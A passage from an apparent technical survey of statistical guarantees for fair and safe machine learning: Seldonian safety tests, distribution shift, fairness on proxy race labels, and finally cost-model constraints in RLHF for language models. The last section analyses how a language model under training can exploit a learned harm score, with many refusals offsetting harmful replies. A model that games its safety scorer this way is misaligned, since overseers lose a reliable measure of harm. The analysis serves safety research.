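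The version based on Student's t predicts the test result in step 2 by applying the test's formula to the candidate set, using the size of the safety set and doubling the margin. It doubles the margin because a model chosen on the candidate set tends to look fairer there than it is. A model that seems likely to fail gets a score worse than any possible squared error, plus the amount by which it exceeds the limit. This steers the search towards models that will pass.

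Step 2 affects how often the algorithm refuses, but not whether the guarantee holds. The model is fixed by step 3, so its complexity does not affect the bound. The same is true of the order-statistic threshold for false alarms. The calibrated constraints of Xue and colleagues add a similar margin during training, but no later test can reject the result.

### Two bounds and what they assume

Let Z̄ be the average of m independent held-out values, such as the paired differences. Thomas and colleagues use two upper bounds on the true mean:

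Hoeffding: Z̄ + b √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)),
Student's t: Z̄ + t σ̂/√m.

In Hoeffding's bound, b is the width of the interval that contains every possible value. In Student's bound, σ̂ is the sample standard deviation and t is the 1 − δ quantile of the t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Hoeffding's bound holds for any distribution with a known range. Student's bound is exact only if the sample average is normally distributed, which is approximately true for most large samples. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on such an approximation quasi-Seldonian.

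Suppose the safety set contains 17,000 pairs, and the differences have a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1. The limit ε is 0.05, and δ is 5%, split equally between the two directions. Student's t-test gives a margin of 1.96/√17,000 = 0.015, so the bound is 0.045 and the model passes. For Hoeffding's bound, assume that grades and predictions both lie between 0 and 4. Errors then lie between −4 and 4 and differences between −8 and 8, so the width of the range, b, is 16 and the margin is 0.167. With this bound, the algorithm would reject even a model with a sample difference of zero, and it would need about 189,000 pairs before any model could pass.

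The published pseudocode sets b to the range of a single prediction error. A difference between two errors has twice that range, so a valid margin is twice as wide as the one in the pseudocode.

Student's bound can fail badly when harm is rare. Suppose a model harms one person in 1,000 and the limit is one in 2,000. A safety set of 500 people contains no harmed person 61% of the time. The sample average and standard deviation are then both zero, so the bound is zero and the model passes. The failure rate is at least 61% instead of the intended 5%. Hoeffding's bound would be 0.055, which is above the limit, so the algorithm would correctly refuse to return the model.

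### The grade experiments

Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 Brazilian students, with nine exam scores each, to predict average grades over the first three semesters. They set ε and δ at 0.05 and used Student's bound. In each run, they left out one student, trained on the others, and predicted the missing student's grade.

Least-squares regression underpredicted women's grades by 0.28 points relative to men's. A neural network and a random forest each had a gap of 0.27. The Seldonian regression had a gap of 0.03 in the other direction and a slightly higher squared error. It never refused to return a model in 43,303 runs, but this is weaker evidence than the same number of independent runs would be, because the training sets in any two runs shared all but one student.

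The team also tried a fixed penalty on the gap. A weight of 0.1 left a gap of 0.26, while a weight of 1 reduced it to 0.04. The user cannot easily know in advance which weight is large enough, whereas ε is in grade points. When the team added the same penalties to the Seldonian algorithm, its gap stayed within the limit with either weight.

A second experiment measured how often each method violated its constraint at different sample sizes. The task was to predict whether a student's average would be at least 3.0, under five fairness constraints in turn. One required the lower selection rate to be at least 80% of the higher one, and another required the two rates to be within 15 percentage points. For each sample size, the team drew 250 training sets and checked the resulting classifiers on a larger set of other students.

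The Seldonian classifiers violated their constraints in fewer than 5% of trials at every sample size. With little data, they often returned no solution, and some of the solutions they did return were less accurate. Ordinary classifiers typically violated the constraints at every size. Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint and Fairlearn, which implements Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method, often failed on small samples, even for the fairness definitions they were designed to enforce.

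Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E*, written by the developers of a toolkit for these algorithms, repeated the experiment with a newer version of Fairlearn and 50 trials per sample size. Fairlearn now reached nearly the best accuracy with almost any amount of data, but still violated the 80% constraint with high probability at most sample sizes. The Seldonian method needed the most data and was the only one that always met the constraints. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fairlearn, because one of its three settings allowed two rates to differ by up to 1.0, which is no restriction.

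### How much data a fair model needs

An artificial example shows why the test needs so much data. Thomas and colleagues simulated job applicants from two equally large groups, whose aptitudes average +1 and −1. The only input is a résumé score, which equals aptitude plus random noise. Because the score is noisy, the best prediction of aptitude is two-thirds of the score. This pulls predictions towards zero, so on average they are too low for the stronger group and too high for the weaker one. The gap between the groups' average errors is 0.67, and giving the regression more data does not remove it.

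With this distribution, a line through zero with slope s has a gap of 2(1 − s). Reducing the gap to 0.1 requires a slope of 0.95, which raises the mean squared error from 0.67 to 0.91. That part of the accuracy loss comes from the constraint itself, so more data cannot remove it.

The test increases the amount of data needed. With 1,000 applicants, the safety set contains about 400 pairs and Student's margin is about 0.13, which is above the limit of 0.1, so the algorithm cannot return a model even if its candidate is fair. In the simulations, Student's version began returning a model in most trials at around 10,000 applicants, and Hoeffding's version at around 300,000. In 200 trials at each sample size, Hoeffding's version never returned a model that broke the limit.

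For the grade constraint, a model's chance of passing the safety test depends on its true gap as well as the sample size. The table assumes a limit of 0.05 and differences with a standard deviation of 1, as before.

| True gap | Passes with 2,000 pairs | Passes with 5,000 pairs | Passes with 17,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 0.03 | 9% | 29% | 74% |
| Just above 0.05 | 2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

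The last row shows that the test is stricter than necessary. An unfair model passes at most 2.5% of the time, half the tolerated 5%, because the test splits δ equally between the two directions. But a model cannot favour women and men at the same time, so only one direction can produce a wrong pass. Testing each direction at the full 5% would keep the guarantee and require about 30% less data for the same margin.

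### What a refusal means for the user

A refusal is easiest to accept when something safe is already in use. Thomas and colleagues also applied the framework to simulated insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, with the constraint that a new dosing rule must not make low blood sugar more prevalent. If the algorithm refuses, the patient stays on the existing rule. In 200 trials it never returned a rule that violated the constraint, and it could improve on the initial rule with one to five months of data. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the same kind of test to language models and suggest reverting to a base model after a refusal. Thomas and colleagues concede that the framework may not suit problems that require a new decision rule.

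The algorithm also doesn't indicate why it returned no model. The constraint may be impossible to meet, two constraints may conflict, or the sample may be too small. Collecting more data helps only in the last case. UMass' *Advanced Topics*, a tutorial from Thomas's group at the University of Massachusetts, lists identifying the reason as an open problem, along with how to divide the data between the candidate and safety sets.

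A model that passes can be less than 95% likely to be safe. Suppose 1,000 universities run the algorithm on different problems. In 100 of them the candidate is fair and passes half the time, which gives 50 fair models. In the other 900 the candidate is unfair and passes 5% of the time, which gives 45 unfair models. The guarantee holds, since only 4.5% of the universities receive an unfair model, but 47% of the returned models are unfair. This is another reason to search carefully for candidates, although the formal guarantee does not depend on it.

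### Trying again after a refusal

After a refusal, users will naturally change the model and run the test again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing an unfair model, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of passing at least one. In general, if each attempt has a failure probability of δ, k attempts can raise the overall failure probability to as much as kδ.

UMass therefore advises using entirely new data for the safety test after a refusal. New data keep the failure probability of the next attempt at δ, but the total probability still grows with each attempt. To limit the total, the user can plan for k attempts and test each one at δ/k. With ten attempts, this raises the multiplier in the grade example from 1.96 to 2.81, so each margin is 43% wider and the same precision requires about twice as much data. If the number of attempts is unknown, the user can test at δ/2, then δ/4,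 then δ/8 and so on, because these probabilities never add up to more than δ.

The correction also works when every attempt uses the same safety data, provided that the user learns only that the previous model failed, because the order of models to try can then be fixed in advance. If the user also sees by how much each model failed and uses that to adjust the next one, the later models depend on the safety data and dividing δ by k is no longer enough. The insulin algorithm avoids this problem by starting with a short list of dosing rules. It tests them all on the same data, at a level made stricter to account for the number of rules, and returns the passing rule with the best predicted performance.

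### Moving a model to another state

The safety test assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the held-out data. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) provides data sets for studying what happens when this assumption is false. It uses US census surveys to create five prediction tasks. Each task has 255 data sets, one for each year from 2014 to 2018 in each of the fifty states and Puerto Rico. The income task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its 2018 national version has 1,664,500 records, compared with 48,842 in the older Adult data set.

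The Adult dataset appears in more than 300 papers on fairness and in many of the experiments described above, but its $50,000 threshold is unusual. In 1994 that income was at the 76th percentile overall and the 89th among women. Ordinary logistic regression is more accurate for women (92.7%) than overall (85%), mostly because so few women are above the threshold. Ding and colleagues varied the threshold and found that equalizing selection rates reduced accuracy significantly more near $25,000 than near $50,000.

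They then applied three fairness methods in each state: one that transforms the data before training, the constrained training of Agarwal and colleagues, and a correction after training. Each method's effect on accuracy and the gap in selection rates varied greatly by state. When they trained a model in one state and tested it in another, accuracy and fairness could each rise or fall. Fairness was more stable over time than accuracy, with or without a fairness method, so a model may transfer better to the same state a few years later than to another state.

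Larger samples do not solve this problem. An average state has about 33,000 records in the 2018 income task, enough to measure a difference in selection rates between two groups of equal size with a standard error of about half a percentage point. A model could pass a strict test in one state and still fail in another. Suppose it selects 60% of graduates and 20% of other people in every state. It would select 40% of men and 40% of women in a state where half of each group are graduates, but 44% of men and 32% of women in a state where 60% of men and 30% of women are graduates.

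### A safety test for a known shift

*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) extends the safety test to a new population from which no data are available. Kalan and colleagues, by contrast, need at least a few examples from the new population to set their false-alarm threshold. The extended test assumes that the shift changes only the frequency of each value of one attribute, such as race or region, and that everything else stays the same within each value.

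If the user knows the new proportions, the test multiplies each held-out value by

φ(t) = (new share of group t) / (old share of group t),

where both shares refer to the cases that the constraint covers. Suppose a constraint caps the false-positive rate for women at 20%. The held-out data contain 1,000 women with negative labels, of whom 80% live in cities and 20% in the countryside. The false-positive rates are 10% and 40%, so the overall rate is 16%. Student's 95% bound is 17.9%, and the model passes. If the new population is split equally between city and countryside, the true rate there is 25%.

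The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for city women and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for rural women. The weighted average is 25%, as it should be. The bound becomes 28.6%, so the algorithm returns no model. The margin almost doubles, from 1.9 to 3.6 points, because the result now depends heavily on only 200 rural women.

Users rarely know the new proportions exactly, so the method also accepts an interval for each group's share and uses the highest bound that any allowed combination produces. If the rural share could be anywhere from 20% to 25%, the highest bound is 19.6% and the model passes. If it could reach 30%, the bound is 21.4% and the algorithm refuses to return it. A cautious user who gives wide intervals will therefore see more refusals.

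In tests on Adult and the Brazilian student data, Giguere and colleagues found that earlier methods, including the original Seldonian algorithm, sometimes violated their constraints after a shift, while the new method did not. The new method rarely refused to return a model when it had a reasonable amount of data, and with enough data it was as accurate as methods without the guarantee. But the team created each shift by resampling the data in exactly the way the method assumes. The experiments confirm that the bound works under its assumptions, but they don't test whether real shifts take this form.

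Differences between states may not fit the assumption that only the proportions of the groups change. The method could handle the graduate example if the user chose the combination of sex and education as the shifting attribute and knew how common each combination was in the new state. It could not handle a state where graduates earn less, because the relation between education and income would have changed within each group.

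### Training against every reweighting

In *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020) train a classifier to be fair under every possible set of weights on the training cases, so the user does not have to specify which attribute will shift. Their motivating example is a classifier for COMPAS whose selection rates differed by at most 2 points between groups. After they reweighted the same cases, the difference was at least 20 points, although the distribution of each feature looked almost unchanged.

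Training is again a game in which one player looks for the weights that make the current classifier most unfair, and the other trains a classifier against the weightings found so far. The first player's problem becomes a linear program once each group's total weight is fixed, so the method solves it for a grid of possible totals. An outer loop does the same for accuracy by shifting weight towards cases the classifier gets wrong. The final classifier is a random mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds.

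Requiring fairness under every possible weighting is too strict. A weighting could put all of group A's weight on the member most likely to be selected and all of group B's on the member least likely to be selected. If the difference between the groups' selection rates must stay within ε for every weighting, no two people's selection probabilities can differ by more than 2ε. With ε at 0.05, a classifier that selects one person with probability 50% must select everyone else with a probability between 40% and 60%, which makes it almost useless.

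The experiments were much less demanding. Mandal and colleagues measured unfairness under weights that stayed within a chosen percentage of equal and left the groups' sizes unchanged. They also trained for only five or ten rounds, whereas their theorem requires a number proportional to n/ε², which is about 500,000 for n = 1,280 training cases and ε = 0.05, before a constant factor. On most of the four data sets, unfairness grew more slowly with the size of the reweighting than with existing methods. On ordinary test data, accuracy fell by at most 5% to 10%, and fairness was about the same as for the other methods except on COMPAS, where it differed by up to 12%.

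Some loss of accuracy is hard to avoid. If a classifier makes a definite decision about each person and selects half of each group, changing the weights by up to 20% can raise the selection rate to 60% in one group and lower it to 40% in the other, whichever people the classifier selects. That is a gap of 20 percentage points, compared with at most 4 for a classifier that selects 10% of each group. A classifier with equal selection rates can therefore become more robust by this measure only by moving those rates closer to 0 or 1, or by randomising some decisions.

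This method needs less knowledge of the shift than Giguere and colleagues' method, but it can only reweight cases already in the sample. If the training data contain no rural women, no set of weights can represent a population that includes them. Each case also keeps its recorded label. The method therefore cannot protect a constraint on error rates against a change in how often people with the same features repay a loan or pass a course, unless the sample contains similar people with both outcomes.

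## Fairness constraints on guessed group membership

The methods described so far assume that the data record each person's group correctly, but many lenders and online platforms have no such record. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022) explain in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* that lenders in the United States may not use race as an input to consumer lending models, and that many companies choose not to ask their customers about it. A company that wants to limit differences between racial groups may therefore guess each person's race and enforce the limit on the guessed groups. It can meet that limit exactly and still treat the real groups very differently.

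A common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a surname with an address:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a person with that surname lives in an area that is home to 0.03% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its white residents. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) puts the odds that the person is Black at three to one, a probability of 75%. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) notes that this calculation assumes surname and address are independent among people of the same race. According to *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published an assessment in 2014 of how its research and fair-lending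 staff applied BISG.

### Equal approval rates for the wrong groups

Suppose 500 members of group A and 500 members of group B apply for loans. The lender guesses that everyone in the West neighbourhood belongs to A and everyone in the East to B, which is right for 80% of applicants. It then approves the higher-income half of applicants from each neighbourhood.

| Neighbourhood (guessed group) | A members approved | B members approved | All approved |
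|---|---|---|---|
| West (A) | 240 of 400 | 10 of 100 | 250 of 500 |
| East (B) | 90 of 100 | 160 of 400 | 250 of 500 |
| Both | 330 of 500 (66%) | 170 of 500 (34%) | 500 of 1,000 |

The guessed groups have equal approval rates, so the lender satisfies demographic parity on its own records, but the real groups' approval rates differ by 32 percentage points. The guessing errors are closely related to the decisions, since the lender approves 90% of the A members it mistakes for B and 10% of the B members it mistakes for A.

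More data brings the sample rates closer to the population rates for the guessed groups, but it does not make the guesses more accurate. *ℓBISG* (2026) shows this for the practice of assigning each person the most probable race. As the sample grows, the measured rate for each race approaches the rate among people labelled with that race, which can differ from the rate among people who belong to it.

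Random errors would be much less harmful. If the guess were wrong for a random 20% of each group, regardless of the lender's decision, the gap between the guessed groups would be 60% of the real gap. Equal rates for the guessed groups would then mean equal rates for the real groups, and the lender could keep the real gap within five points by limiting the guessed gap to three.

Using probabilities instead of hard labels does not solve the problem. If each West resident counts as 0.8 of an A member and each East resident as 0.2, the weighted approval rates are still 50% for both groups. *Principled Frequentist Estimation* cites earlier work that found weighted estimates understate disparities when guessing errors correlate with outcomes. They can also overstate disparities, depending on the sign of the correlation. If B members had the higher approval rate within each neighbourhood, the weighted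 estimate would overstate A's advantage.

### Meta's limit on estimated race

A fairness limit on inferred race has been part of a US court settlement since 2022. The Justice Department had alleged that Meta's algorithms showed housing advertisements to audiences whose sex and "estimated race/ethnicity" differed from those of the users eligible to see them. Meta agreed to build a system that adjusts advertisers' bids to reduce the difference. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe the measure it must control:

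variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|.

A group's delivered share is its share of the ad's views. Its eligible share is its share of all the ad views that the eligible audience received in the previous 30 days. Meta infers race with BISG and a 50% probability threshold. Among ads with at least 1,000 views, 81% must have a variance by race of at most 10%, and 61% must have a variance of at most 5%. The targets for sex, which users report themselves, are stricter, at 91.7% and 84.5% of ads.

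The loan example shows how this measure can miss a disparity. If the 1,000 applicants were an equally active eligible audience and the 500 approvals were ad views, the variance would be zero by guessed group but 16% by real group, which exceeds both limits.

Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, checked Meta's implementation of BISG and its variance calculations. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reports that the system met the agreed standards. Guidehouse acknowledged that the choice of threshold could affect the results but accepted 50% as best practice. BISG can be implemented correctly and still guess a person's race wrong, and Imana and colleagues warn that such errors may hide disparities.

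Their own experiments give some indirect reassurance. They selected Black voters from some North Carolina media markets and white voters from others, so the location of an ad view revealed the viewer's recorded race. With Meta's system active, Black users received 42% of views on average, close to their estimated 43% share of the audience, though an average across ads can hide large differences in individual ads.

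### A bound on the real violation

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, bound the damage that wrong labels can do. Let pⱼ be the distribution of features and outcomes in real group j, and p̂ⱼ the distribution in the corresponding guessed group. The total variation distance between them, TV(pⱼ, p̂ⱼ), is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. If the constraint score varies by at most 1 from person to person, then

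constraint value for real group j ≤ constraint value for guessed group j + TV(pⱼ, p̂ⱼ).

This distance is hard to measure without real labels. Wang and colleagues show that when the real and guessed groups are the same size, the distance is at most the share of the real group's members who have the wrong label. In the loan example that share is 20%, so each group's real approval rate must be within 20 points of the overall 50%. The lender could reach those limits, approving 70% of A and 30% of B, by approving every A member in the East and no B member in the West while still approving 250 people in each neighbourhood.

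The condition on group sizes matters in practice because if B members made up 30% of every neighbourhood, a 50% threshold would label nobody as B, and the lender would have no guessed B group on which to enforce the constraint.

### Training for the worst possible labels

Wang and colleagues turn the bound into a training method using distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Like Mandal and colleagues, they require the model to satisfy the constraint under the worst reweighting of the training cases, but they keep the weights for each group within a set distance of the guessed group's distribution. If the allowed distance is large enough, the constraint is guaranteed to hold for the real groups, but the model must also satisfy it under reweightings that no pattern of labelling errors could produce.

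Their other method, soft group assignments, rules out many of those cases. It needs an estimate of how often each guessed label matches each real group, which can come from a separate data set containing only guessed and real group labels. The opponent chooses what share of people really belong to each group within each combination of decision, true outcome and guessed group, but these shares must agree with the estimated rates.

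Suppose the lender approved only 10% of each guessed group. DRO would allow for a real approval rate of up to 30% in group A. Soft assignments would give a limit of 20%, which is the highest rate possible, since it would be reached only if all 100 people the lender approved belonged to A.

The experiments used Adult, with three racial groups, and a Taiwanese credit-card data set, with three education groups. On Adult, each group's true-positive rate could fall at most five percentage points below the overall rate. On the credit data, true-positive and false-positive rates each had a three-point tolerance. Wang and colleagues gave the wrong group label to a randomly chosen 10% to 50% of people. Each entry gives the test error and then the largest average violation for a real group.

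| Wrong labels | Adult, DRO | Adult, soft assignments | Credit, DRO | Credit, soft assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.2%; 0.002 | 14.8%; −0.048 | 20.6%; −0.006 | 18.2%; 0.000 |
| 30% | 21.6%; −0.044 | 15.8%; 0.002 | 21.2%; −0.006 | 19.8%; −0.025 |
| 50% | 21.9%; −0.030 | 21.8%; 0.004 | 21.1%; −0.015 | 21.1%; −0.014 |

The few positive violations are within one standard error of zero. With correct labels, ordinary constrained training had an error of 14.6% on Adult and 18.0% on the credit data. When half the labels were wrong, both robust methods were only slightly more accurate than making the same prediction for everyone, which has an error of about 24% on Adult and 22% on the credit data.

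Ordinary training on the guessed group labels kept the error low and satisfied the constraint for the guessed groups, but violations for the real groups grew as more labels were wrong. This happened even though the labelling errors were random, probably because the model used the guessed label as an input. It could raise the scores of everyone labelled as belonging to a group, which doesn't help members who were mislabelled.

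Researchers have since extended the robust approach to other measures. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) applies DRO to differences in AUC and proves a similar bound.

### What a good proxy must count correctly

Robust training takes the guesses as given, whereas Diana and colleagues ask how to make better ones. They imagine one organisation that has real group labels and trains a proxy, a function ẑ(x) that estimates group membership from other features. Other organisations then use the proxy to train their own models. For demographic parity, the proxy must satisfy

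|E[z·1(h(x) = 1)] / E[z] − E[ẑ(x)·1(h(x) = 1)] / E[ẑ(x)]| ≤ α

for every group and every model h in the class that those organisations might train. Here z is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The first fraction is the group's real selection rate and the second is the rate measured with the proxy. If the proxy rates of two groups are equal, their real rates differ by at most 2α.

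This is a form of multiaccuracy, which requires a predictor's errors to average to zero or close to it over each of many sets of people. Here, each set is the people selected by one of the models. The neighbourhood proxy in the loan example fails the condition because it gives an estimate of 250 A members among the approved applicants when there are actually 330, so α is at least 0.16.

A proxy that also uses income can get the count right. The table implies that 96% of approved applicants from the West belong to A, as do 64% of rejected ones. In the East the figures are 36% and 4%. If the proxy assigns these probabilities to higher and lower earners in each neighbourhood, it counts 250 × 0.96 + 250 × 0.36 = 330 approved applicants from A. Rounding the four probabilities to hard labels gives back the original guesses, which are right for only 80% of people, so the proxy is no better at identifying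 individuals. But it measures both groups' approval rates exactly.

A more accurate proxy can also allow a larger gap in real approval rates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants belong to B, and the proxy recognises 50 of them and labels everyone else as A, so it is right for 95% of applicants. If a lender approves half of each guessed group but none of the 50 unrecognised B members, the real approval rates are 25% for B and 53% for A.

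For demographic parity, the probability of group membership given all the features that the later models use is always a perfect proxy. Equal error rates are harder to handle because they depend on which people each model misclassifies, and therefore on the true outcomes. For equal error rates, the same probability is sure to work only if group and outcome are independent given the features. Diana and colleagues therefore train the proxy on outcomes from sample tasks. In each round, an auditor looks for the model whose errors the proxy miscounts most, and the training algorithm adjusts the proxy to correct the count.

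The proxy is learned from a sample, so it has its own generalisation error. The sample size in their guarantee grows with the complexity of both the proxy and the later models, and with roughly the inverse fifth power of the smallest group's share, so halving that share can require 32 times as much data.

### Tests on New York census data

Diana and colleagues tested linear proxies for race, sex and age on six prediction tasks from Ding and colleagues' census data. The models trained using these proxies had to have similar error rates across groups and could not use any of the three attributes as inputs. The comparison included a logistic regression that guessed a hard label and a linear regression without the multiaccuracy condition.

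On the income task, the multiaccurate proxy for age worked almost as well as the real attribute and brought the gap in error rates close to zero. The two simpler proxies could not reduce the gap below about one percentage point. For race, the gap was about 0.3 points larger with the multiaccurate proxy than with the real labels, and the overall error was about one point higher. Plain linear regression often worked well too.

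All three proxies for sex failed when the task was to predict long commutes. Using the real labels reduced the gap almost to zero, but the smallest gaps with the proxies were between 1.2 and 1.8 points. The multiaccurate proxy did slightly worse than plain regression, perhaps because a linear function is too simple to satisfy the multiaccuracy condition on this task. Most of the gaps in these experiments were small even without a constraint, so the results are weak evidence of how well the proxies would correct a large disparity.

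*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) studies a related problem where the fairness goal for the final model is multiaccuracy. It uses proxy labels to derive upper bounds on the violation for the real groups, and finds that correcting a model for the proxy groups can substantially reduce that violation.

### What a small sample with real labels can do

The value of a small labelled sample depends on what it records besides people's real and guessed groups. With those alone, it can show how often the guesses are wrong. For 400 people and an error rate of 20%, the standard error of that estimate is two percentage points. That is precise enough for the robust methods, but in the loan example, even an exact error rate would leave the approval rates anywhere between 30% and 70%.

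If the sample also contains the features that the model uses, the lender can train a multiaccurate proxy or measure the real gap directly. With 250 members of each group, the standard error of the estimated gap in the loan example is 4.2 points. A sample of this size would easily reveal a 32-point gap, but checking a five-point limit with a standard error of one point would take about 9,000 people. The sample must also represent the applicants, and people who volunteer their race may differ from those who do not.

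Diana and colleagues recommend using the labelled sample to train one model with the proxy and another with the real attribute, and discarding the proxy if the two perform differently. In their experiments, every proxy failure was visible in the training data. The result applies only to the task and population tested, and an organisation that receives the proxy without real labels cannot repeat the comparison when either changes.

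## A learned harm score as the safety constraint on a language model

Developers who want to limit harm train a second model to estimate how harmful a chatbot's replies are, because no data set records this for replies it has yet to write. Like a guessed group label, the estimate can be wrong in ways that more data of the same kind will not correct. Unlike a lender's applicants, a language model's replies change during training, so training can steer the model towards replies that the estimate gets wrong.

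### Separate judgements of help and harm

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and a language model learns to write replies with a high predicted reward. A single preference mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, and the two can conflict. A detailed answer to a request for criminal advice may be both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal.

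Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two judgements:

1. Crowdworkers label each reply safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They also rank replies to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. A reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
3. The language model learns to maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0, where x is a prompt, y is the model's reply and d sets how strict the limit is.

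The third step uses the Lagrangian method, so the multiplier rises while the mean cost is above the limit.

Under the cost model, the probability that people rank reply y as more harmful than reply y′ is σ(C(y) − C(y′)), where C is the harm score and σ is the sigmoid. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so rankings alone cannot determine the score above which a reply counts as harmful. Training on safety labels sets that threshold at zero by pushing the scores of unsafe replies above it and those of safe replies below it.

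Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to the language model Alpaca-7B. In each round they labelled replies from the latest model and trained new reward and cost models, and from the second round they added prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. Crowdworkers flagged 53.08% of the original model's replies as harmful, but only 2.45% after the third round. The cost models ranked only about three-quarters of test pairs correctly, and their accuracy in classifying replies as safe or unsafe fell from 95.6% in the first round to about 85% in the next two. The crowdworkers agreed on safety only 66.5% of the time.

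This procedure uses a learned score in place of actual harm, and a sample of prompts in place of the questions users will ask. It also limits the average score instead of the score of each reply. Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as C ≤ 0 for every reply, then switched to the mean because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee safety for all possible replies. They call the result a "surrogate objective".

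### Nine refusals and one harmful reply

Suppose a model writes ten replies. Nine are firm refusals that each score −20, and one gives dangerous instructions and scores +50. The mean score is −13, which satisfies a limit of zero. Because the constraint has slack, the multiplier falls and training concentrates on helpfulness, even though one reply in ten is harmful.

Milder harm can be far more common. If refusals score −20 and harmful replies score +5, a limit of zero on the mean score allows 80% of replies to be harmful. Lowering the limit to −10 still allows 40%. The covariance constraint on selection rates had the same weakness, because it averaged an unbounded score when the requirement was about a count.

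Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation" and show that it happens in training. They started from a model whose mean cost was already below the limit, although the cost model rated nearly half its replies unsafe. Further training with the mean constraint did not make the model safer.

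A limit on the share of replies with a positive score would prevent this. Training a classifier requires a smooth surrogate for that share, but reinforcement learning does not, because it makes sampled replies more or less likely according to their scores without differentiating the score. However, such a limit penalizes a slightly harmful reply as much as a catastrophic one.

### High-confidence RLHF

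Chittepu and colleagues keep the mean constraint but add the kind of held-out safety test used for student grades. Their method, high-confidence RLHF, trains a candidate model under the stricter constraint

mean cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ τ,

where τ is the limit. The safety test then applies Student's bound to the cost model's scores for the candidate's replies to held-out prompts.

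The multiple K has one part that depends on the size of the training batches and another that depends on the number of held-out prompts. Chittepu and colleagues multiply the first part by 4 and the second by 2 to allow for the many candidates considered during training. With batches of 64, 4,000 held-out prompts and a tolerated failure probability δ of 10%, K is about 0.69. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10, the training target is a mean 6.9 below the limit, although passing the test requires a margin of only 0.2. Much of the method's advantage over Safe RLHF may therefore come from its stricter target, which Safe RLHF could also adopt by lowering its limit.

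The theorem guarantees that the algorithm has at most a δ probability of returning a language model whose mean cost score exceeds τ on prompts from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Student's bound relies on a normal approximation. The printed algorithm compares the bound with zero instead of τ, so it is correct only when τ is zero.

The guarantee does not cover individual replies, so the ten replies above could pass. It also does not cover new kinds of prompts, and Chittepu and colleagues note that harmful requests may become more common after release and that users may rephrase them to avoid detection. Most importantly, the guarantee applies to the cost model's score rather than to harm as people would judge it. The standard deviation in the constraint measures how much scores vary between replies, so the margin does not widen when the cost model gives wrong scores with high confidence.

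The limit's meaning is also less clear than in Safe RLHF, because Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on rankings alone, without the safety labels. Adding 5 to every score would leave the training loss unchanged but could make a language model that passes the test fail it. A mean score below zero therefore does not imply that a typical reply is safe.

### Results on three small models

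The experiments used Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B, which have 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The trained cost model classified 97% to 99% of the replies from high-confidence RLHF as safe. When this method and Safe RLHF both gave safe replies, the reward model scored the high-confidence reply higher 70% of the time for LLaMA3.2-3B and 92% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B.

To measure the failure rate, Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with the smallest model, each with 1,000 training prompts resampled from the same data. Every candidate passed the safety test, and every candidate's mean harm score was also within the limit on a larger held-out set. If the trials were independent, zero failures in 30 would put the failure rate below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just inside the tolerated 10%. But the resampled data sets overlap, so this bound may not hold. And because no candidate exceeded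 the limit, the trials did not show whether the test would reject one that did.

Another experiment tried five limits from 0 to −12 on LLaMA3.2-3B, with 4,000 prompts reserved for the safety test. High-confidence RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The experiment had only one run at each limit, and the cost model again supplied the scores.

GPT-4 provided an independent check by comparing replies from the LLaMA3.2-3B models. On 100 new prompts, it rated high-confidence RLHF as less harmful than Safe RLHF in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The helpfulness result was clearer, with 55 wins and 30 losses for high-confidence RLHF. On a separate set of prompts about crime, privacy and other safety topics, high-confidence RLHF won 28% of comparisons and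 lost 17%. These results support a modest improvement, but because GPT-4 only compared the two methods, they do not measure how often either one produced harmful replies.

### Penalising each harmful reply

Peng and colleagues replace the mean cost with the mean of max(0, C), so a very safe reply cannot offset a harmful one. For the ten replies above, this penalty is 5 instead of −13. The weight on the penalty rises whenever a batch contains a reply with a positive score and never falls, but they cap it to keep training stable.

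Their theorem shows that this problem is equivalent to requiring C ≤ 0 for every reply, provided the weight has no cap. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every possible reply some probability, including harmful ones, so it can make violations very rare but cannot eliminate them. The method uses one weight for all replies instead of the pointwise multipliers discussed earlier.

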